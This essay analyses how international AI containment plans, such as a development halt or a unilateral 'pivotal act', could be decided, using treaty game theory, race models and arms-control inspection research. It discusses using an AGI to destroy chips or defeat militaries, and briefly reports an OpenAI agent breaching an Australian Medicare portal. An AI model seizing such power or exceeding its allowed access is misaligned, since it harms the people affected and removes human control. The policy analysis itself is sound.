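Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any actor can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If fifty actors each independently judge a harmful act correctly 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with it is 92%.

Requiring consent changes these odds but can also block good acts. In the table, each actor also has an assumed 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good act.

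| Who must judge the act to be good | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the rule blocks a good act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 40% | Almost zero |
| Any two | 9% | Almost zero |
| Any six | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 40% |

Under these assumptions, an actor is much less dangerous if it has to find even one partner who agrees. If blocking a good act is as bad as allowing a harmful one, requiring unanimity is no better than letting anyone act, because the most pessimistic actor then decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* similarly objects that people with a veto make mistakes too. Governments may also use a veto to protect their own interests. If each of ten governments has an independent 30% chance of blocking a good plan for selfish reasons, all ten will approve it only about 3% of the time.

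Wentworth gave an example of a good act that a consent rule might block. He imagined a harmless virus that would make people immune to all other viruses. He thought someone should obviously release it, because official approval would take at least a decade while people kept dying. The example assumes that the virus is harmless and works. In practice, someone would have to judge whether both were true, and the curse is about errors in that judgement.

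*Against Multilateralism* (2019) gives a milder example of acting without permission. In many Scandinavian countries, anyone may walk across other people's land without asking, as long as they don't disturb the natural environment. A walker who misjudges this does little damage, but a mistaken pivotal act might be impossible to undo, so the case for requiring someone else's approval is much stronger.

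The calculation also depends heavily on the actors' errors being independent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, so their agreement reflects only one person's judgement. If all ten actors in the table relied on the same expert, they would all be right or wrong together, and a harmful act would have a 5% chance of going ahead under every rule. AI developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. This makes the curse weaker than the 40% figure implies, but it also makes consent among developers less useful. A government with its own experts would add more protection than another company that trusts the same experts as the other developers.

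Only actors able to carry out the act count towards the total. On Yudkowsky's figures there would be one at first and six after two years. If each had a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistaken act would rise from 5% to 26%. A developer that is the only one able to act therefore escapes the curse, but its own chance of error could be far above 5% when using an AGI that nobody has tested at such a task.

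### What acting alone requires

A lone actor needs a lead long enough to build an AGI, check it and use it before anyone else catches up. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take thirty years or more. A pivotal act might need an AI that is safe for only one task, which could take less time, but Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might be only six months behind the American leaders. A long lead would make acting alone more feasible, but it would also give the leader more time to show others the danger and negotiate. It therefore favours acting alone only if negotiation is close to hopeless. The argument thus depends again on Wentworth's comparison, for which neither side has good numbers.

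The actor would also have to hide the plan. A commenter under Critch's first post doubted that this was possible, because the nearest government would seize a company as soon as it learned that the company had AGI. He also argued that even a brilliant system would need time and resources, since it would have to wait for people to build new machinery, factories and supply chains. Each of these gives outsiders a chance to notice. A company that kept its intention completely secret would not alarm its rivals, and that alarm is a large part of the harm Critch describes. But the company would also lose the chance to have an outsider catch its mistake, and in the table that chance cuts the risk of a harmful act from 40% to 9%.

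The effect must also last. Another commenter asked what the team would do the day after destroying the world's AI chips. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their factories in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the team would need an AI able to defeat every military, and would then have to govern or win governments over. Building an AI that could do all that safely might be almost as hard as building one that is safe in general, although a pivotal act was attractive because it demanded less. Someone conceded in reply that destroying the chips wouldn't count as a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* likewise says the term shouldn't cover acts that delay AGI by a few years or decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a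 decade or more, so destruction alone would probably only delay AGI.

This last requirement matters most for whether a lone actor can do without consent. If a single act could make dangerous AI impossible forever, the lack of consent would be a moral objection but might not be a practical one. Yudkowsky disowns his own example, and an alternative that one commenter preferred would involve monitoring AI projects worldwide and intervening whenever one became dangerous. That requires continuing enforcement, much as a halt does. A lone actor would have to maintain it by force for as long as the danger lasted, or ask for help from governments whose projects it had just shut down.

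## Models of membership, delay and depth

When a plan needs the help of several governments, its designers have to decide how many to admit and when. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice, mostly for pollution treaties. Their results don't apply directly to AI, because a halt that stops half the dangerous projects may only postpone the disaster, whereas a treaty that stops half the world's pollution provides roughly half the benefit of stopping all of it.

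### Why large coalitions tend to ask for little

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studies what governments will agree to when no higher authority can enforce a treaty. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving, and it grows only as long as some outsider would gain by joining. He finds that when many countries share a resource, these treaties can achieve little more than countries would without cooperating.

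Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, works through a simple version in a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. There are *N* identical countries. If a country cuts its pollution by *q* and the world's total cut is *Q*, the country's payoff is

*wQ* − *cq*²/2.

Every country benefits from the total cut but pays only for its own. Outside a treaty, each country therefore cuts by *w/c*. If *k* countries sign a treaty and maximise their combined payoff, each cuts by *kw/c*, because each takes account of the benefit to all *k*. The other members cut more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes leaving.

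Barrett calculates the payoffs for ten countries, with *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has two members, an outsider's payoff is 4,600 whether or not it joins, and Barrett assumes that it does. Once there are three members, joining would lower an outsider's payoff from 6,200 to 5,600, so the treaty stops growing and achieves only about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. All ten countries would be much better off in a treaty together, but any one of them could then raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

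Other assumptions about costs and benefits sometimes produce large treaties, but only when cooperation makes little difference. This is because one departure from a large treaty does little harm to the remaining members. They would reduce their own efforts only slightly in response, which is too weak a threat to keep anyone in.

Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so they could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a breach. In Barrett's example, this threat would hold any number of countries together if they valued next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. But he doubts that anyone would believe it, because all the countries would want to resume cooperating after a breach. He therefore allows only punishments that the other members would still want to carry out once a breach had happened. In the FAO report, he applies this rule to rich countries paying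 poorer ones to conserve wildlife, and calculates how much full cooperation would add to the combined payoff of twenty rich countries. A group of up to 71 countries could sustain full cooperation if the costs and benefits made this gain only 0.02 units, but a group of at most three could if they made it 1,823 units.

Splitting the world into two treaties, with an American and a Chinese bloc each restraining its own members, doesn't solve the problem. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements if there are many countries. More hopefully, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) find in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a treaty can be large and grow over time if its members cooperate only partly. That suggests a shallow treaty might attract enough members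 to become useful, but a halt whose ceiling is too high to prevent dangerous AI would be useless however many countries joined.

### When one outsider can defeat the agreement

Suppose a halt works only if every capable actor stops. Actor *i* gains *Bᵢ* from a working halt and loses *Cᵢ* by stopping its own projects. If everyone else has joined, the last actor gets *Bᵢ* − *Cᵢ* by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins whenever *Bᵢ* is larger than *Cᵢ*. Unlike an outsider in Barrett's model, it can't benefit while continuing its own projects, because the halt fails if it stays out.

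A halt among all of them would then be stable, but so would a world in which nobody stops, because an actor that stopped alone would lose *Cᵢ* and gain nothing. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar change in climate policy, arguing that if each nation prefers to do its part once a majority has promised to do theirs, the temptation to cheat shrinks and the main task becomes coordination. This supports MIRI's claim that rivals who share a great fear can cooperate, provided they all believe that the others will stop too.

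However, they must all share the fear. A government may think *Cᵢ* is larger than *Bᵢ* because it doubts the danger or expects to profit from advanced AI. The chance that everyone agrees falls as the number of capable actors grows, as with any plan that needs unanimity. Leaving the doubters out doesn't help, because they can still build the AI.

A halt also creates a temptation that is missing from the pollution model. An outsider that is years behind can keep working while the leaders stand still. It avoids the losses that come with stopping and may become the leader, and the danger arrives only when it nears the leaders' level. For several years, then, it may think that it is benefiting without taking on any risk.

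The members need a way to change that calculation. In Barrett's basic model, they can punish only by doing less themselves, which in a halt would mean restarting their own AI projects. Scher and colleagues propose that members instead refuse to sell chips to outsiders, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) also argues that a climate treaty must enforce both joining and compliance, but he warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. If so, sanctions can't fully replace other countries' belief that the treaty is fair, because those countries have to apply the sanctions.

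Benefit-sharing can also change countries' incentives, depending on when the benefits arrive. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes between the incentives to accept deep commitments, to remain in the treaty and to comply with it. A large delivery of chips when a country signs gives it a reason to join but little reason to stay. Smaller yearly deliveries, which inspectors can stop after a breach, give it a reason to accept deep commitments, remain in the treaty and comply.

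### Admitting the most willing first

Another group of models covers the terms that members choose after joining. The standard argument for starting small comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They assume that members vote on one policy for everyone, so each reluctant member pulls the result towards weaker terms.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states ordered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. Under majority rule, the middle member gets its preferred level. That is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five most willing join, so the smaller group has stricter terms. The original model requires a two-thirds majority, but smaller groups have stricter terms there too.

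A treaty with stricter terms can cut pollution less than a looser treaty with more members. Suppose that the eleven states want to emit 1, 2, 3, up to 11 units, and that the vote sets a ceiling on each member's emissions. Without a treaty, they emit a total of 66 units. The five-member treaty has a ceiling of 3 and cuts the total only to 63, because the six largest polluters are outside it. The eleven-member treaty has a ceiling of 6 and cuts the total to 51.

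A halt depends less on the total than on the most dangerous project. If the same numbers measure the size of AI training runs, and any run above 8 could cause a catastrophe, the wide treaty's ceiling of 6 prevents this, while the narrow one leaves three states free to exceed 8. But if the danger begins at 5, both treaties fail, since even the wide one permits runs of size 6. A halt works only if its ceiling is below the danger level and binds every capable actor, so neither breadth nor depth can make up for a serious lack of the other. A ceiling stricter than necessary only makes joining more burdensome.

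Nobody knows the danger level, so people disagree widely about the ceiling. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, find that recent proposals would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments have chosen thresholds at the top of that range or above it. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI used 10²⁶ for its reporting rules. These thresholds trigger extra duties, not a ban, so they don't show what ceiling a government would accept in a halt. Still, a vote among governments might well produce a higher ceiling than the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft.

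Downs and colleagues recommend starting with the most willing states and admitting others as they become ready to accept strict terms. For a halt to AI development, the most willing states may not be the most capable. Ten worried countries without advanced chips could agree to very strict limits and still stop nothing. MIRI's draft admits states roughly in order of power, starting with the United States and China. This makes terms harder to agree on, but the agreement would cover states that have AI development to restrain.

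Adding members later makes an agreement harder to change if each new one gets a veto. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which examines the world trade system and its practice of deciding by consensus, argues that an organisation may become less able to promote cooperation as it grows, even if broad membership did not reduce the depth of cooperation at the start. A halt would be especially vulnerable to this, because its members would have to lower the training ceiling as algorithms improved. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for reviewing thresholds at least once a year and another for doing so as often as every couple of months. If many members had vetoes, at least one would often block a needed change, even if each was unlikely to object.

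A treaty can admit a state without giving it that veto. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar division for international AI summits. Countries with advanced AI, and possibly the leading companies, would discuss how to govern the most capable systems. A larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public. The smaller group would periodically review its admission criteria so that more countries could join. This arrangement keeps technical decisions among a few participants but gives the larger group a voice mainly on other subjects.

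### Giving members different obligations

Gilligan argues that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from the assumption that every member must have the same policy. If two countries are willing to cut pollution a lot, a reluctant third country only wants permission to pollute more itself, and has no reason to demand that the other two also pollute more.

In his model, each state has its own preferred level of pollution and wants the others to emit nothing. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. If any invited state refuses, the talks continue, possibly with a different proposer. The limits must leave each member at least as well off as it would expect to be if it refused. They must also make cheating unprofitable, given that the other members punish a cheat by polluting freely for a while.

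Under these assumptions, adding a state never loosens the limits on existing members other than the proposer, and can tighten them. The new member's cuts benefit everyone, so the others are willing to do more in return. In Gilligan's example of five states, four prefer to emit 1 unit each and the fifth prefers 2.

| | Proposer | Three other low polluters, each | High polluter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
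| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the high polluter | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

Including the high polluter lowers its own emissions and makes three of the other limits much stricter, but it would still prefer to stay outside while the other four made cuts. It signs because the model doesn't allow a treaty to begin until every invited state has accepted, which Gilligan admits is a limitation. His states also know each other's preferences exactly, so they agree in the first round and nobody suffers from a delay. Real governments would have to find out what a reluctant state would accept. If they refused to start a halt without it, that state could use the danger of waiting to demand better terms.

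Gilligan's solution also doesn't work for the most important term of a halt, the limit on training runs. In his example, the high polluter keeps a limit of 1.34, about two-thirds of what it wanted. If these were training runs and anything above 1.2 were dangerous, the treaty would permit a dangerous run even with all five members. The danger from a model doesn't depend on which country trained it, so every member needs a limit below the danger level.

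Other terms can differ between countries. A rich country could pay more of the inspection costs, a country with weak security could hold fewer chips, and a reluctant government could receive compensation. MIRI's draft, for example, gives inspectors less access to sensitive military sites. Such differences may persuade a reluctant state to accept the common ceiling, so a halt's designers have reason to be flexible about everything except the ceiling and the checks needed to enforce it.

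### The risk during a race

The treaty models leave out the danger that grows while governments negotiate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, where *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

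The result depends on what the teams know about each other:

- If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1).
- If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

In each case, a team chooses complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams usually make the race riskier, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. Greater enmity also raises the risk, since it makes losing worse. The table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas when *e* = 1.

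| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Their own skill | 8% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 45% | 67% | 83% |

When μ is 4, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the race is safer. Knowledge of skill still makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close risks losing if it is careful. Of the three cases, the safest is always the one in which no team knows any team's skill. When both μ and *e* are low, knowing only one's own skill can be riskier than knowing everyone's.

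An extra team can even reduce the risk when enmity is very low. If μ is 1, *e* is 0.1 and teams know only their own skill, going from two teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 39.4% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more safety precautions. The effect is small and disappears when enmity is higher.

This model helps separate the effects of different inclusiveness provisions. Adding a country without an AI project to a treaty leaves *n* unchanged, while merging two projects reduces it. Benefit-sharing could lower *e*, because a team that will receive part of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing. With five teams, μ = 4 and everyone's skill known, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 45% to 27%. But if the shared benefits included chips that helped five more teams enter the race, the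 chance would rise to 44%. Sharing profits or access to finished models instead would avoid most of that problem.

The harm from knowledge is a problem for a halt, because members must learn about each other's projects. However, the teams in the model can't use what they learn to make or enforce an agreement. Discovering that a rival is close gives a team in a race a reason to hurry, but in a working halt it could lead to an inspection. The danger may therefore be greatest after governments have exchanged information but before they have agreed to stop.

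### Waiting a year for more members

A simple calculation with invented numbers compares the risk of waiting with the benefit of a wider agreement. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month until an agreement exists, and any failure of the agreement after that is a catastrophe. Governments can start a narrow agreement now, which fails at a rate of 3% a year, or take 12 months to negotiate a wide one, which fails at 1% a year.

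If the halt must last *T* years from the start of the agreement, the chances of survival are

narrow: 0.97ᵀ

wide: 0.99¹² × 0.99ᵀ ≈ 0.886 × 0.99ᵀ.

The factor 0.99¹² is the chance of surviving the twelve months of negotiation. The table also includes a narrow agreement that becomes wide after one year and has a 1% chance of failing each year after that.

| Length of halt | Narrow now | Wide after 12 months | Narrow now, wide after one year |
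|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| 6 years | 83% | 83% | 92% |
| 10 years | 74% | 80% | 89% |
| 20 years | 54% | 72% | 80% |

The narrow agreement is better if the halt lasts less than about six years, and the wide one is better if it lasts longer. Waiting for the wide agreement adds about 11 percentage points of risk at the start, but the wide agreement then reduces risk by about 2 points a year, so it takes about six years to offset the delay. If the risk before an agreement were only 0.2% a month, this would take little more than a year. At 2% a month, it would take almost twelve years. The choice therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the next year of AI development is, which people dispute when they argue over the pace of progress.

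The calculation also assumes that wide agreements fail less often, which may be true because fewer capable actors remain outside them. But Barrett's model suggests the opposite, since larger treaties are harder to hold together when cooperation is valuable. If both agreements failed at 3% a year, waiting would reduce the chance of survival over ten years from 74% to 65%. Past security agreements offer some evidence on which effect is stronger.

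Assuming a constant failure rate is another simplification. If only the United States and China joined a pact, the risk of failure would be low at first and rise sharply as the next developer caught up, which favours starting with those two countries and adding others quickly. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, and if governments had time to repair a broken agreement, failures would matter less and an early start would look better.

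In the table, starting narrow and widening later is the best choice for every length of halt. That result depends on outsiders still being willing to join. Countries that had no part in the founding may resent it, or may have spent the year building their own AI projects. If they refuse, the agreement stays narrow, and survival over ten years is 74% instead of 89%. Starting narrow therefore beats waiting for a wide agreement only if the chance that outsiders join after a year is above about 43%.

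Resentment might also delay the outsiders' entry or weaken the agreement after they join. In this example, a narrow start still beats waiting if the outsiders join within about six years. But if they join after one year and the agreement then has a 2% chance of failing each year instead of 1%, the chance of survival over ten years is 81%, barely better than the 80% from waiting. The founders could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of entry at the start and promising newcomers a say in later decisions, though promising them a veto would make the training ceiling harder to change.

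## Secrecy, inspection and leaks

A government needs information to take part in decisions about a containment plan, and everyone who receives that information could leak it. How much this matters depends on what information is shared. People can vote on a halt without seeing a company's code, but an inspector may have to look closely at how the company trains its models.

### What a plan might hide

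| Secret | Who must not learn it | What a public vote exposes | What seats for more governments expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who might misuse the model | Nothing | Nothing, unless members receive copies |
| Training algorithms | Developers outside the plan, and members who might cheat | Nothing | The methods that members inspect or judge |
| Chip locations | Thieves, and states that might attack the sites | Nothing, if voters approve only the rules | Every site on a list that members share |
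| A project's existence | Anyone able to stop it | The project | The project |
| The decision process | Usually nobody, apart from its intelligence sources | The rules | The rules and some of the discussions |

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished system without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help. Benefit-sharing adds to this danger only if members receive copies of the model, and they could receive profits or use the model over the internet instead. However, MIRI's draft halt lets the technical body demand copies of any model whose training it monitors. These models would be fairly weak, because the draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP.

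Algorithms are harder to protect because an engineer can remember a method and use it elsewhere. Under the draft, the members' representatives who classify research would probably have to learn something about a dangerous method to judge it. They could vote on broad categories and leave the details to a smaller group, but then they would have to trust that group.

Whether to hide a project's existence depends on the plan. A pivotal act has to stay hidden, while a halt works only if members can find every large project. Barnett and Scher describe an intermediate situation, in which states slow each other by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Security would then have to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists while letting governments see each other's progress.

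The decision process rarely needs the same protection. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject key steps in a US government project. Congress could publicly debate who sits on the board and what evidence it must see before approving a training run, and none of this would reveal the model.

### How inspection can help an attacker

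Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal between a state that could secretly arm and a rival that wants to stop it. Both would gain by avoiding an arms race or a war. The first state keeps the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in the current period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under punishment, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the state puts on the next period. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

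The faster a secret programme is likely to succeed, the better the rival's chance of detecting it must be. Suppose that *S* = 2, *G* = 8, *k* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each period, the rival needs at least a 27% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the rival needs at least a 68% chance.

A deal can also allow only so much inspection, because inspection can show the rival where and how to attack. Beyond a certain point, the rival would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires a 68% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detection reveals too much, no deal is possible. A less revealing method that raised this limit to 75% would allow a deal.

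Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon, so distrust alone would not prevent one. Daley (2026) is less optimistic about AI. In *Proving the Negative*, he argues that a leader in AI that expects a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to warn a rival of its progress.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the problem. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could show his enemies how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman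 think fully open inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That claim is less certain than their explanation of Saddam's behaviour, because the United States also wanted him out of power.

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that a better inspection method can make a deal possible. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

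### What an inspector would learn at a data centre

Scher and colleagues admit that verification may leak sensitive information, a risk that follows directly from their own rules. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data. The body's inspectors would work under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and couldn't take away data or storage devices. These precautions would help protect medical records and trade secrets in the training data, but an inspector could still remember a clever training method.

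Members would also have to register the location, type and number of the chips in every large cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. An enemy could use this list to choose targets. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The register would therefore reveal most about small sites and military computers that other governments hadn't identified.

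The public doesn't need this list. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. A halt could likewise have public rules and a confidential register.

Coe and Vaynman expect the danger of inspection to depend on how closely inspectors must look and on what other secrets are in the same place. Data centres can hold many other secrets, because the same chips may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. Daley warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a company organises its training runs. Under the draft, members would keep AI chips apart from most other computers, so inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. The draft's lighter inspection of sensitive sites also protects military secrets, but it makes cheating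 easier at military data centres.

Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on arms control and emerging technology, argues that tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. Daley adds that a rival could store today's inspection records and analyse them later with stronger AI. He expects a vicious circle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, and its rival becomes doubtful and demands more access.

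Wide participation could help here. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. A Brazilian inspector at an American data centre would probably have less use for its secrets than a Chinese inspector would. Both sides would still have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that no spy agency had infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly did with inspectors in Iraq. The draft halt gives up some of this protection because its technical body would share information about declared training runs with Washington and Beijing.

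### Checking without learning everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a procedure called managed access to limit what inspectors learn. When one member accuses another and inspectors arrive at short notice, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to checking whether relevant substances are present, and it may let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

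The convention also makes these inspections hard to block, because its 41-member council can stop one only if three-quarters of the members vote against it within twelve hours. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could stop an inspection alone. A larger council can therefore make a treaty easier to enforce if blocking action requires a large majority. However, no member state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has seldom been tested in serious disputes between enemies.

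Refusing inspections also has drawbacks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about proprietary information. The convention has no formal inspection process, and a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it.

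Some checks on AI chips would reveal very few secrets. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore check that a data centre has only slow cables, without reading any of its data. Scher and colleagues include limits on connection speed among their options, but new training methods that need less communication between chips could make these limits ineffective.

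Other methods check the work itself. An operator could declare what its chips did, and inspectors could rerun part of that work to see whether the results match. The operator would need some assurance that the checking machine wasn't copying its secrets, and the inspectors would need to know that the operator hadn't tampered with the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method provides evidence about declared chips but doesn't help find undeclared ones.

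A related technique, confidential computing, hides data from the owner of the machine that processes it and can certify which software is running. Microsoft already sells confidential computing for running AI models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its customers can verify which versions of the model, software and instructions are approved. A company can therefore prove something about a model without publishing it, but verifying a halt requires evidence about training, from operators who may be trying to cheat.

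Scale is another obstacle. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, but in April *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that existing confidential computing couldn't cover work spread across several GPUs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would. Measuring electricity from outside is less intrusive, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work took place.

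Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole inspection system could keep compliance data separate from secrets that a hostile state is trying to extract. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

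Voters may also want proof that the checks work before they consent to them, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that evaders could use published research on verification as a guide. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearance, or one that all parties trust, could test the system, keep sensitive methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margins of error. Governments without a seat on the panel would have to trust those conclusions.

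### How much time secrecy buys

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines the case for secrecy and distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, because it lets more people use and improve the technology. He worries most about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI.

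Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and wants to spend four months on safety tests. It can do so and stay in front. But if publishing its code has cut that lead to two months, it would fall behind while running the same tests. Openness about code and science can therefore make it impossible to develop carefully and still win. A developer can be open about its safety techniques and goals without publishing its model, and Bostrom thinks this kind of openness is more likely to be beneficial. Shared safety techniques help whoever wins, and stated goals give outsiders something to judge the project by.

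His argument matters most if secrecy preserves a long lead. One way to estimate that lead is to compare closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in November 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025. The two estimates used different measures, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's.

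The three-month gap is only a rough measure of the effect of secrecy. Companies may use their best models internally before release, which would make the true gap longer. Open-weight developers may also trail because they have fewer chips, so publishing the leader's algorithms might not close the gap completely. But if the estimate is about right, a thief who published a new model's weights on release day would give the public its capabilities only about three months early.

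With such a short lead, delay threatens a race strategy more than leaks do. A referendum campaign could easily last longer than three months, so rivals might catch up even if nothing leaked. The lead is also too short for much safety work, which weakens the case for relying on secrecy.

Secrecy about existing models could matter much more under a halt. If nobody may train a replacement, the weights of the most capable closed model could stay out of reach for as long as the halt lasts. A single leak would permanently end that protection, because nobody can reliably recall every copy. A halt therefore needs strict security for weights, no matter how many parties take part in its decisions.

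### Secrets kept from the wrong people

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work from the American public and most of Congress. Harry Truman received his first full briefing in late April 1945, after almost three months as vice president and nearly two weeks as president. By then, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had passed information from the Los Alamos laboratory to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

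These leaks came from people the project trusted, so excluding voters did nothing to prevent them. International participation did contribute, because Fuchs arrived with the British team. Hall was American and later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. His case suggests that excluding others can give insiders a reason to leak. But it is only one case, and secrecy may still have slowed the Soviet Union by limiting the number of insiders.

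Secrecy can also keep information from those who need it to protect themselves. In 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it weeks after the company did. In that time, officials couldn't investigate the breach or decide whom to warn. OpenAI could have given them the information they needed in a private warning, without revealing the model's weights or training methods. A containment plan could require such warnings for every affected country, including those with no vote on the plan.

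Public consent conflicts directly with secrecy only when a plan depends on hiding a project's existence, as a pivotal act does. Voters can approve the limits, decision rules and penalties of a halt without seeing weights, algorithms or a map of data centres. Sharing the benefits of AI puts the weights at risk only if it involves sharing copies of them.

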